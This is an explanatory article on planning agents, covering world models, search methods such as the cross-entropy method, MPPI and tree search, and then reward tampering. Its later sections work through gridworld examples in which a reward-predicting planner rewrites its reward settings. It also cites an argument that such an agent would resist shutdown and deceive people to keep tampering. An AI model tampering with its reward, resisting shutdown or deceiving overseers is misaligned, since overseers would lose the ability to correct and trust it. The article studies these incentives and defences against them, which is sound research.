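# Agents that plan by simulating policies and scoring them with a fixed reward evaluator

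## The parts of a planning agent

A planning agent simulates possible courses of action in a model of its surroundings, scores each predicted future, and follows the course that scores best. Some chess and Go programs work this way, as do some robots. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can choose actions to maximize numerical reward. Much of the research on planning agents concerns better models and faster search. A smaller literature, mostly in AI safety, studies where the score comes from and what it gives the agent reason to do.

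*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller with all the parts of a planning agent. A neural network, trained on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, predicts how a scene will change when the robot moves. To set a task, the operator supplies one photograph of the finished state. The software then searches for the sequence of movements whose predicted outcome is closest to that photograph. It measures closeness as the distance between two sets of features, the numbers that a second, fixed network computes from an image.

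The predicting network is the world model. One simulated future is a rollout. Whatever assigns the score is the evaluator, which in this robot is the distance to the photograph. In other systems it may be a reward function that somebody wrote by hand, a model trained on human judgments, or a learned estimate of how well things will go from here. The whole agent is a loop:

1. Observe the current situation.
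2. Simulate a number of candidate courses of action.
3. Score each rollout.
4. Carry out the first action of the best one.
5. Observe again and start over.

The agent takes only the first action and then plans again because predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and a new observation corrects them. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes an earlier robot planner of the same family that uses the same cycle. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the general method decision-time planning, since the agent plans when it has to act.

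### What the planner maximises

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state (for a robot vacuum cleaner, perhaps the positions of the dirt and the furniture) and the agent picks an action. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. A planner's world model is its own version of the transition model. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A fixed list of movements, like those the RoboJEPA software compares, is about the simplest policy possible, because it prescribes the same actions whatever happens. A reward is a number assigned to each state, and the horizon is the last step the planner looks ahead to.

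The planner is after the policy with the highest value. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of a policy π at time t essentially like this:

V(π) = E[ R(Sₜ₊₁) + R(Sₜ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ) | sₜ, π ]

- sₜ is the state the agent is in now.
- Sₜ₊₁ up to Sₘ are the states still to come. The capital letter marks them as uncertain.
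- m is the final time step, the horizon.
- R(Sᵢ) is the reward for state Sᵢ, where i is any step from t+1 to m.
- E is the expectation: the average over all the futures that could follow, with each future counting in proportion to its probability.
- The bar means "given". Everything before it depends on starting in sₜ and acting by π.

If a policy has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 10 and otherwise leads to one worth nothing, its value is 9. The sum begins at t+1 because no action can change the state the agent is already in. The planner computes or estimates V(π) for each candidate policy and follows the one with the highest value. When the world model is learned, the average is over predicted futures, so the value is only as accurate as the predictions.

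Many versions of the formula add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more for every step of delay. Murphy's example uses γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, and the agent prefers the quicker route. With γ = 0, the agent considers only its immediate reward. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when the task has no end. Everitt and colleagues assume a last step m, so they can leave γ out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

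The setting itself assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the rules of change stay the same over time. In the simplest case, the agent also sees the whole state, which a robot with one camera does not. Everitt and colleagues treat the first two assumptions as a fair approximation of the real world, provided "state" is defined broadly enough. For an agent acting freely in the world, the state might have to include the entire universe.

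### Learning a policy without planning

An agent can learn to collect reward without simulating anything. In policy-gradient training, for instance, the agent acts and receives rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The trained policy maps states directly to actions. It need not represent any future or compute a score when it acts, because the reward was already used to adjust the policy during training.

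A planner uses its evaluator while it is deciding. As Murphy points out, developers can therefore train a world model on data that contains no rewards and later use it to plan for any reward function. If someone changes the reward function, the planner's choices can change immediately, whereas a policy produced directly by training would generally need more training.

Planning is slow because the planner has to search at every step, while direct learning tends to require a lot of experience. Murphy gives the example of Rainbow, an agent for Atari video games that learns without a world model. It needs millions of frames, many days' worth of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes.

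Many systems combine planning with a learned policy. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searches ahead using the known rules of the game, while a trained network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. Its successor, MuZero, also learns its world model. Other agents, such as those in the Dreamer series, use the world model to generate training data for a policy, then act on the policy without searching. The relevant questions here are whether an agent scores simulated futures when it chooses an action and, if so, what does the scoring.

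### Three things called reward

Suppose a family buys a cleaning robot and wants it to get credit for keeping the floors clean. This is the intended reward. The manufacturer cannot program what the family wants directly, so it installs a program that awards a point for every minute in which the robot's dirt sensor finds nothing. This program is the implemented reward function. If it sends the robot the number 43, that number is the observed reward.

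A cleaning robot's score may not match how clean the floor is, even when nobody has interfered. If the sensor never reaches under the sofa, the program will give a perfect score to a room that is still dirty there. If dust covers the sensor, the robot may receive a high score that reflects only that dust, even though the program is running exactly as its author wrote it.

This kind of gap is normal outside games. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an Atari game comes with a score and a board game with a winner, but ordering food or answering email comes with neither. For those tasks, the objective exists only in the user's intentions. Designers therefore approximate it with an evaluator that they write by hand or train on people's feedback. RoboJEPA's distance to a photograph is also an approximation, because the operator wants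 the object in the right place, while the software measures how similar two images are.

Everitt and colleagues built their analysis on this three-way distinction to study a worse possibility than a poor approximation. A capable enough agent might interfere with the implemented reward function, or with the information that reaches it, which they call reward tampering. The formula for V(π) does not address this possibility, since R could be either a number the agent expects to receive in the future or the score computed by the program installed today.

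### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through their ideas in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. This one contains a diamond, three rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it from the neighbouring square. The starting position looks like this, with letters and numbers added for reference:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
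| 1 | | rock | | goal | goal |
| 2 | agent | | rock | | |
| 3 | | diamond | | | rock |
| 4 | | | | | |

At every time step, the reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there, so each diamond adds 1 for every step it stays and each rock subtracts 1. In this basic version, nothing can alter that rule, and it is exactly what the designer wants, so the intended, implemented and observed rewards are the same.

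The numbers are easy to check by hand. Let the game have 20 time steps. The agent can step down to a3 and walk right twice, which pushes the diamond to d3. It then goes around underneath, down to c4 and right to d4, and walks up twice, which leaves the diamond on d1. That takes seven moves, so the diamond is in the goal area from step 8 to step 20. Here is how a planner would score that policy and three others:

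| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond, then stop | 13 |
| Deliver the diamond, then push in the rock from e3 | 5 |
| Never move | 0 |
| Push in only the rock from e3 | −12 |

In the second row, the rock arrives five moves after the diamond and cancels the diamond's reward for the last eight steps. A planner choosing among these four candidates delivers the diamond and stops.

If we change the reward rule so that rocks earn +1 and diamonds earn -1, the world model still predicts the same four futures, but their ranking reverses and the planner goes for the rock. Its knowledge of the board and its skill at searching stay the same.

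### Reading a causal influence diagram

With four policies on twenty squares, one can calculate the answer directly. For larger questions about what an agent has reason to bring about, researchers draw causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what can affect what. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond nodes for the scores it maximises, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow means causal influence, while a dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

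A diagram of a short version of the gridworld would show states S₁, S₂ and S₃, actions A₁ and A₂, and a reward for each state. Solid arrows would run from S₁ and A₁ to S₂, from S₂ and A₂ to S₃, and from each state to its reward. Dotted arrows would run from S₁ to A₁ and from S₂ to A₂.

The diagrams help identify instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it can cause it and doing so raises its score. Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from a decision to a score. The diamond's position at step 2 is part of S₂, which lies on the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The starting position S₁ affects the score, but no arrow leads to it from any action, so changing it cannot be an instrumental goal. If the agent's wheels scuffed the floor and the reward ignored scuffs, the actions would affect the scuffs,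 but no path would lead from the scuffs to a score. The agent might well leave scuff marks as a by-product, but leaving them would not be an instrumental goal.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a precise version of this rule for diagrams with a single decision, which includes the case where an agent chooses a whole policy at once. In its example, a system picks posts for a social media user and is scored by clicks. Posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The system has an incentive to control opinions if, whichever best policy it follows, the expected number of clicks would change if the user saw the same post but held the opinions that some other post would have produced. If the diagram has no directed path from posts to clicks through opinions, no set of numbers can produce this incentive, but if there is such a path, at least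 one set does.

A missing path in the diagram rules out an instrumental goal, but a path that is present doesn't prove there is one, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, and the actual dependence may be zero. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and its conclusions are only as reliable as the arrows someone drew. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes between whether the best policies would gain from controlling something and why a particular agent chose its policy.

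When X affects a score only through the agent's own later actions, the only instrumental reason to influence X is to make it more informative, as when someone turns on a light before looking for their keys.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues also propose a repair for the social media system that changes only how it scores posts. It would use the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of real clicks. The posts could still sway the user's opinions, but those changed opinions would no longer affect the score. This works only if the model's predictions reflect the user's original preferences and not the effects of earlier posts.

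In the RoboJEPA experiments, Zholus and colleagues varied the size of the world model and kept the evaluator and nearly all the search settings fixed for each robot. Robots planning with the smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those using models with 2 billion parameters or more kept it closed. A comparison that changes the source of the score and keeps the search and the world model fixed reveals more about the safety of planning agents.

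## How candidate policies are simulated and compared

The four policies in the gridworld table are a tiny share of the possible ones. An agent choosing among four moves at each of 20 time steps has 4²⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer simulating a million of them per second would need almost 13 days to finish. Each extra step multiplies the number by four. That count covers only fixed sequences of moves, whereas a policy that takes the board into account has to specify a move for every arrangement of the agent, the diamond and the rocks. There are 310,080 arrangements if no two things share a square, so the number of such policies has nearly 187,000 digits.

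On a board this small, a program can save computation by starting at the last time step, working out the best move in each arrangement, and going backwards one step at a time. This method, called dynamic programming, takes about 25 million simulated moves here. But it has to visit every state, so it doesn't work for a robot whose states are camera pictures. A robot arm also has infinitely many options at each step, because it can move by any amount. Practical planners instead simulate a limited number of candidates, often a few hundred at a time, and use their scores to decide what to try next.

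### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method makes random guesses, keeps the best ones, and guesses again near them. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use it to plan with a small world model called LeWM. Like many robotics researchers, they work with a cost, which is a score with the sign reversed, so the planner looks for the lowest number. The search goes like this:

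1. Give each action in the plan an average and a spread.
2. Draw a batch of action sequences at random from bell curves with those averages and spreads.
3. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the cheapest few, called the elites.
5. Replace the averages and spreads with those of the elites, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the final average is the plan.

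Take a cart that stands still at position 0 and should be standing still at position 4 two steps later. Each push changes the cart's velocity, and the cart then moves by its new velocity. The cost is the final distance from 4 plus the final speed. Suppose the planner draws six sequences per round and keeps two, starting with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 3 for both pushes:

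| Round | First push | Second push | Final position | Final velocity | Cost | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 4 | −5 | 3 | −1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 8 | |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 9 | |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −3 | 11 | |
| 2 | 3.5 | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | −4.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2.5 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
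| 2 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | |
| 2 | 4.5 | −2 | 7 | 2.5 | 5.5 | |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 6 | |

The elites of round 1 average a push of 3 followed by a push of −3, with spreads of 1 and 2. Round 2 samples plans using these averages and spreads, and its elites average 3.75 and −3.75, with spreads of 0.25 and 0.75. If the planner stopped here, the cart would come to rest at 3.75. The cost of the average plan fell from 4 before the search to 1 after round 1 and 0.25 after round 2. The best possible plan, 4 and then −4, has a cost of 0.

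The shrinking spread lets the search settle on a plan, but it can shrink too early. Maes and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee the best plan overall and becomes hard to use when the space of possible actions is large. Averaging can also cause problems. If half of the elites steer left around a pillar and half steer right, their average drives straight into it. Later rounds usually settle on one side, though not necessarily the better one.

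### Weighting every sample

In round 2, the cross-entropy method gave the sequences costing 0.5 and 1 the same influence and ignored the one costing 1.5. Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, uses every sample and weights it by its cost. Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*, introduced the method. The planner takes its current plan, adds random changes to make many variations, simulates them all, and gives variation k the weight

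wₖ = exp(−Sₖ/λ) / [exp(−S₁/λ) + … + exp(−S_K/λ)]

- Sₖ is the cost of variation k.
- K is the number of variations.
- λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the weights favour cheap variations.

The new plan is the weighted average of all the variations. A λ close to zero puts nearly all the weight on the best-scoring variation, and a very large λ gives nearly a plain average. With λ = 1, four of the six sequences in round 2 get weights of about 48%, 29%, 18% and 4%, and the last two share less than 1%. The resulting plan is a push of 3.45 and then one of −3.18. *Sampling at Scale* (2026), a paper on planning for several agents at once, still uses this rule, with α in place of 1/λ.

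MPPI can be very fast because a graphics processor can simulate all the variations at once. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps. They fitted the world model to 30 minutes of human driving. Planning 40 times per second, with 1,200 rollouts of 2.5 seconds each, takes about 4.8 million model predictions per second.

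For comparison, they also built a cross-entropy planner for the car. They kept its spread fixed because it would otherwise shrink quickly once the search had found a good plan, and on a track a good plan can become a terrible one within a few time steps. Their MPPI planner draws most of its variations around the previous plan, but that plan may be worthless after the car hits a bump, so the planner draws a small share (under 1%) around zero instead.

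### Searching a tree of moves

Pushes can be averaged, but chess moves can't. For games, and for other problems with a limited choice of actions, planners usually build a tree. The current position is the root, each move leads to a new position, and each path down the tree is one possible course of play. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program grows the tree a little with every simulation and spends most of its effort on promising branches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases:

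1. Selection: starting at the root, follow the moves that currently look most worth exploring.
2. Expansion: on reaching a position that is not in the tree yet, add it.
3. Evaluation: estimate how good the new position is.
4. Backup: pass this estimate back up the path and update the average value of every move on it.

Early versions evaluated a position by playing random moves from it and averaging the results, as *AlphaZeroES* (2024) describes. AlphaZero and MuZero instead use a trained network's estimate.

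Selection has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the search has barely tried. A common rule picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far, and U is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- P is the probability that a trained policy network gives the move.
- N is the number of times the search has passed through this position.
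- n is the number of times it has tried this move.
- c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 12 times. It tried move A ten times, with an average value of 0.6, and move B twice, with an average of 0.5. The network gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4. With the bonuses added, A scores 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76 and B scores 0.5 + 0.46 = 0.96, so the next simulation goes through B, although A has the higher average. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so if its values stay low, the search returns to A. At the end, the program favours the moves it visited most.

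Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave MuZero 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. More search helped considerably in Go but only slightly in Atari, where the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. They suggest that a less accurate world model may explain this. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy network. The network had been trained to imitate the search results, and by then it had apparently learned most of what search could add.

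### Fixed plans and replanning

The cart followed a fixed list of two pushes, which could not change in response to anything that happened along the way. Under the definitions in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), such a list is a non-stationary policy, meaning its rule may change with the time step.

In a world without surprises, the best fixed list of movements does as well as the best policy, but elsewhere being unable to react can matter a lot. For example, a delivery robot might be heading for a building with two doors, one of which is locked. Each door is equally likely to be the locked one, and the robot can't tell which it is until it arrives. A list of movements has to commit to a door in advance, so it succeeds half the time, while a policy of taking whichever door is open always succeeds.

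A planner that compares only fixed lists of actions can gain much of the flexibility of one that compares policies by replanning as it acts. The robot can go to the left door, find it locked, plan again and go in on the right, even though its first plan had no step for a locked door.

Even with replanning, comparing fixed lists of actions is not equivalent to comparing policies. Suppose a delivery through either door is worth 1, and the robot could instead leave the parcel in a box across the street for a guaranteed 0.7. A planner comparing fixed lists values the trip to the doors at 0.5 and chooses the box. The trip was actually worth 1 because the robot would have replanned on arrival, but none of the lists accounted for that. A tree search in chess avoids this mistake about the opponent's moves because the tree includes a separate reply to each one.

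Replanning does not make up for a short horizon. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Q-Learning* (2020) explains that a short horizon makes a planner very short-sighted when rewards are rare. Its rollouts may contain no rewards with which to compare policies. A common remedy is to add a learned estimate of the rewards that come after the rollout ends.

Systems differ in how often they replan. The racing car replans at every step, starting from the rest of its old plan. LeWM carries out all 25 actions of a plan before making another. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested LeWM on a task in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube. The arm succeeded in 64% of attempts with a single plan and in 70% with replanning.

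### What the world model predicts

AlphaZero simulates with the exact rules of its game, so its predicted positions are always right. Most real-world problems have no exact known rules, so a planner needs a model learned from data. Comparing MuZero with AlphaZero directly tests how much a learned model weakens play, because MuZero searches in much the same way but had to learn how the games work. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It kept up even when both programs had about ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than the searches used in MuZero's training.

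A learned model can predict future pictures or compressed descriptions of them. Pictures are easy for people to check, but a model that predicts every leaf in the background uses computation on details that rarely affect the plan. A compressed description is a short list of numbers for each picture. LeWM, for example, reduces an image of about 150,000 numbers to 192. MuZero goes further by not requiring its internal state to hold enough information to reconstruct the board, as long as it yields accurate predictions of rewards, values and good moves. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the family that includes LeWM and V-JEPA 2 as learning which parts of the future are predictable and relevant.

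*V-JEPA 2* compares the two approaches on a real robot arm, using V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts features, and Cosmos, a video generator that the researchers had adapted to the robot. Both planned one action ahead with ten rounds of the cross-entropy method, on the same kind of graphics card. Choosing an action took four minutes with Cosmos at 80 samples per round and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC at 800, so each V-JEPA 2-AC rollout was about 150 times faster. V-JEPA 2-AC also did better at most tasks. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, compared with 0% for Cosmos. Some of that gap may be due to Cosmos having a tenth as many candidates to choose from, rather than to worse predictions.

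Compressing pictures into features can lose detail. When Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn LeWM's predictions back into pictures, the overall scene was right, but details such as the angle of the gripper were partly lost. A planner cannot aim for a difference that its features leave out. In the extreme case, called collapse, the network gives every picture nearly the same features. Its predictions are then almost perfectly accurate but useless for planning, because every future appears to match the goal. To prevent this, LeWM's training includes a second objective that forces the features to spread out.

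### Training a policy inside the model

All of these searches start again whenever the agent has to act. An agent can instead simulate beforehand and store the result in a policy, which researchers call training in imagination. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. Dreamer 4 learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

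A world model first learned to predict the recorded video from the players' actions. Next, a policy learned to imitate the players, and a network learned to predict rewards. The policy then practiced inside the world model. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment, and then the policy repeatedly picks an action and the world model predicts what follows. The reward network scores the imagined states, and another network estimates the rewards still to come after the rollout ends. The training algorithm makes an action more likely if it turned out better than estimated and less likely if it turned out worse, and it penalizes the policy for moving too far from the imitation policy.

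The hardest test was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 did it in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour games, while the imitation policy never did. Imagined practice also raised the share of games in which the agent made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before diamonds, from 17% to 29%. It made almost no difference to easy steps such as collecting wood, which the imitation policy had already mastered.

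Giving Dreamer 4 a new goal would take more training, whereas LeWM only needs a different goal picture.

### How far ahead current systems look

Here are the three recent systems side by side:

| System | What it simulates | How far ahead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Features of a robot arm's camera image | 1 action, moving the gripper at most about 13 cm | 8,000 rollouts and 16 seconds per action |
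| LeWM | 192 features per image, in simulated tasks | 25 actions | 3,000 or 9,000 rollouts, under a second per plan |
| Dreamer 4 | Compressed Minecraft video that can be turned back into pictures | Training halves the weight of a reward about 11.5 seconds away | 256 to 1,024 specialized chips for training; 21 simulated frames per second on one graphics processor |

V-JEPA 2-AC can manage longer tasks only because people break them into stages. To move a cup, the operator supplies three photographs showing the cup in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner works towards each photograph in turn, taking 4, 10 and 4 actions. With the last photograph alone, a planner that looks one action ahead would gain little by reaching for the cup first. Looking further ahead would mean searching many more action sequences, and prediction errors would build up because each prediction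 is the input for the next.

LeWM has only 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a planner built on a large pretrained vision network. It plans further ahead by grouping actions into blocks of five, so 25 actions take five predictions. These settings have become fairly standard. For example, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) uses the same five blocks, with 300 samples, 30 elites and 30 rounds.

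Dreamer 4 needs a much larger model than earlier Dreamers, with 2 billion parameters, and Murphy notes that sampling from it is slower. But it simulates complicated events well enough for a person to play inside it. Hafner and colleagues had a player attempt 16 tasks in the simulated game, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and the player completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

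Faster hardware would let all three systems simulate more, but more simulation doesn't always produce better plans. Tian and colleagues found that extra rounds of the cross-entropy method sometimes replaced a plan that worked with one that worked only in the world model's predictions.

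## Predicting the reward or applying the current reward function

The cross-entropy method, MPPI and tree search work the same way whether a rollout's score is a forecast of the reward the agent will receive or the output of the current reward function run on the simulated states. For most tasks, the resulting plan is also the same. Placing stones on a Go board can't change how the game counts territory, so a perfect forecast of the reward would match a direct calculation of it. Leaving prediction errors aside, the two scores differ only when a policy changes the reward function.

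An agent could change its own reward even in a video game. Everitt and colleagues point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. They also imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to design an update that keeps its reward at the maximum forever.

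### Two scoring rules

In a second version of the gridworld, Everitt and colleagues put the reward function on the board. Two squares hold its settings, which are the points for each diamond in the goal area and the points for each rock. A setting switches between +1 and −1 whenever the agent steps on its square. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the pair of settings, and θₜ for the pair in force at time t. The reward for a state S under settings θ is

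R(S; θ) = θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

A reward-predicting planner gives a policy π the value

V(π) = E[ Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + Rₘ | sₜ, π ]

where Rᵢ is the reward that arrives at step i. A current-evaluator planner uses

V(π) = E[ R(Sₜ₊₁; θₜ) + R(Sₜ₊₂; θₜ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₜ) | sₜ, π ]

The reward at step i depends on the settings in force at that step, so Rᵢ equals R(Sᵢ; θᵢ). The two formulas therefore differ only in the subscript on θ. A reward-predicting planner scores each future state with the settings that will apply by then (θᵢ), while a current-evaluator planner scores all of them with today's settings (θₜ).

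Both rules fit into the same planning loop. The reward-predicting version needs a model that predicts rewards. The current-evaluator version needs only a model that predicts states and a copy of the current reward function to score them. Everitt and colleagues call the second version current-RF optimization.

If the settings change, a current-evaluator planner will use the new ones the next time it plans. Its assumptions about those later decisions can matter a lot, but they make no difference when it compares two policies that are fixed from beginning to end.

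### A ten-step example

Let the game last 10 steps and start with the settings the designer wants, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The world model is accurate, and the planner is choosing between two policies:

- The honest policy delivers a diamond at step 3 and then stops. The diamond is in the goal area for 8 steps.
- The tampering policy first steps on the rock setting, so that rocks count +1. The detour delays the diamond until step 5, and a rock follows at step 7. The diamond is in the goal area for 6 steps and the rock for 4.

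| Policy | Predicted reward | Score under the current function |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 8 |
| Tampering | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

The reward-predicting planner tampers, while the current-evaluator planner delivers its diamond and stops. Both accurately simulate the same two futures. The current-evaluator planner's world model may even predict that tampering would bring in 10 points, but the planner doesn't count those points when it scores the futures.

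The difference between the two rules' scores for tampering grows with the length of the game. In a game of m steps, the honest policy is worth m − 2 under both rules. The tampering policy is worth 2m − 10 in predicted reward, so it scores higher whenever m is greater than 8. In a game of 100 steps, it scores 190 against 98. Under the current function it is worth 2 however long the game lasts, because the rock cancels out the diamond from step 7 onwards. A short horizon can therefore hide the problem, since a reward-predicting planner that looked only seven steps ahead would leave the settings alone but might change them if more computing power let it look further.

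The planner doesn't have to be sure that tampering will work, either. Suppose it assigns probability q to the switch working, and expects the rock to reduce its reward as before if the switch fails. The predicted reward is then 10q + 2(1 − q), which exceeds 8 when q is above 75%. In the 100-step game, a probability of about 51% is enough.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers the extreme case of a long horizon, an agent that maximizes the sum of all rewards from now until the end of time. It argues that such an agent would want to tamper with its reward and to prevent anyone from switching it off or stopping the tampering afterwards. The prospect of tampering later would therefore give the agent a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now. This reasoning is sound for an agent that maximizes expected future reward, but whether training produces such agents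 is a separate question.

In a causal influence diagram of the modified gridworld, the incentive to tamper with the reward function comes from the path A₁ → θ₂ → R₂, since the first action can change the settings and the settings affect the reward. When a current-evaluator planner makes its first decision, every score depends instead on θ₁, which no action can influence because it is already in place. Later settings can affect the score only indirectly, by changing what the agent goes on to do. Everitt and colleagues note that even a reward-predicting planner has no reason to tamper with the function if the function already gives every state the maximum reward.

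### Where the idea came from

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it finds a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward function tampering, through this work, and they credit him with the solution.

One part of a Gödel machine interacts with the outside world. Another searches for a proof that rewriting the machine's code in a particular way now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search. Utility would typically be the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's lifetime. Once the machine finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher.

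The utility function is part of the code, so the machine could rewrite it too. But the theorem compares the two futures using the utility function the machine has at the time. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine might change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. On the ten-step board, the machine would have to justify a rewrite that made rocks count +1 by using the old utility function, under which the rewrite leads to 2 points instead of 8. If the machine's axioms are true, there is no proof that this rewrite is better.

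This protects less than it seems to, because Schmidhuber's typical utility function adds up reward inputs, which are numbers that reach the machine from outside. A Gödel machine with this function has no reason to replace it, but would benefit from making the incoming numbers large. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best strategy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, as fast as possible. The machine might then delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. So if a utility function only reads a number that the agent can influence, the agent can keep the function intact and still end up with a worthless goal.

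In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed the observation-utility maximizer, an agent that predicts whole sequences of actions and observations and scores each sequence with its utility function. It treats a reward signal, if there is one, as just another observation rather than as the goal. The predicted sequence for the tampering policy would include the move onto the rock setting, so the function could still count the rock as −1 whatever reward came in. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider this the main advantage of utility functions over rewards: the goal can take the agent's own actions into account, which can make it pointless to manipulate the signal. However, someone has to write a function that takes those actions into account correctly. Dewey also allowed for uncertainty about which function is right by having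 the agent average over several candidates, weighted by how probable each is given the agent's experience.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, compares the two designs to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is crowded" uses the word to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. A current-evaluator planner uses its reward function by running it on the futures it simulates. A reward-predicting planner has a world model that describes the reward function along with the rocks and walls, and it forecasts what the function will output. A plan might therefore change the reward function, as it might change anything else the model describes.

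Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the idea into theorems. Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward that depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Once it does, it has a perfect score and only needs to stop anyone from changing the function back. If it had judged the command by its original function, it would have seen no benefit, since typing the command doesn't win any games.

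"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time. This makes the result stronger, because a real agent would have far less power to modify itself and so fewer ways to go wrong. The proof also assumes that a change inside the agent doesn't by itself affect what the environment sends back.

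Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent of this sort has an optimal policy that leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later proved that essentially every optimal policy does this in all the situations the agent actually encounters. The stronger result matters for safety because an agent may have several optimal policies, and if only one were harmless, the agent might pick another. The utility function also doesn't need to penalize self-modification. This is useful because some modifications are beneficial, such as a faster program that behaves the same way, and it may be hard to write a penalty that allows only those.

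### Why a world model is not enough

All of these designs use some model of what will happen next, but Everitt and colleagues argue in the 2019 version of their paper that planning with a world model does not by itself keep an agent from tampering. If the model predicts a high reward for tampering, a planner that uses it has a reason to tamper.

Many agents that plan with a learned model learn from experience how one state leads to another and how much reward comes with it. Everitt and colleagues consider it safe to learn the state transitions. Learning to predict rewards is a problem because the agent learns from the rewards it actually received. Once some of those have been tampered with, a good reward model will predict high reward for certain kinds of tampering.

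Suppose an agent on the ten-step board starts with records of ordinary play, in which every diamond added a point and every rock subtracted one. A reward model trained on these records gives 8 to the honest policy and 2 to the tampering policy, exactly as the current reward function does, so the planner chooses the honest policy. Then the agent happens to step on the rock setting a few times, and the rocks in the goal area start to earn points. After more training, the model predicts that each rock will earn a point once the agent has visited that square. This more accurate model gives 10 to the tampering policy, so the same search algorithm now chooses it.

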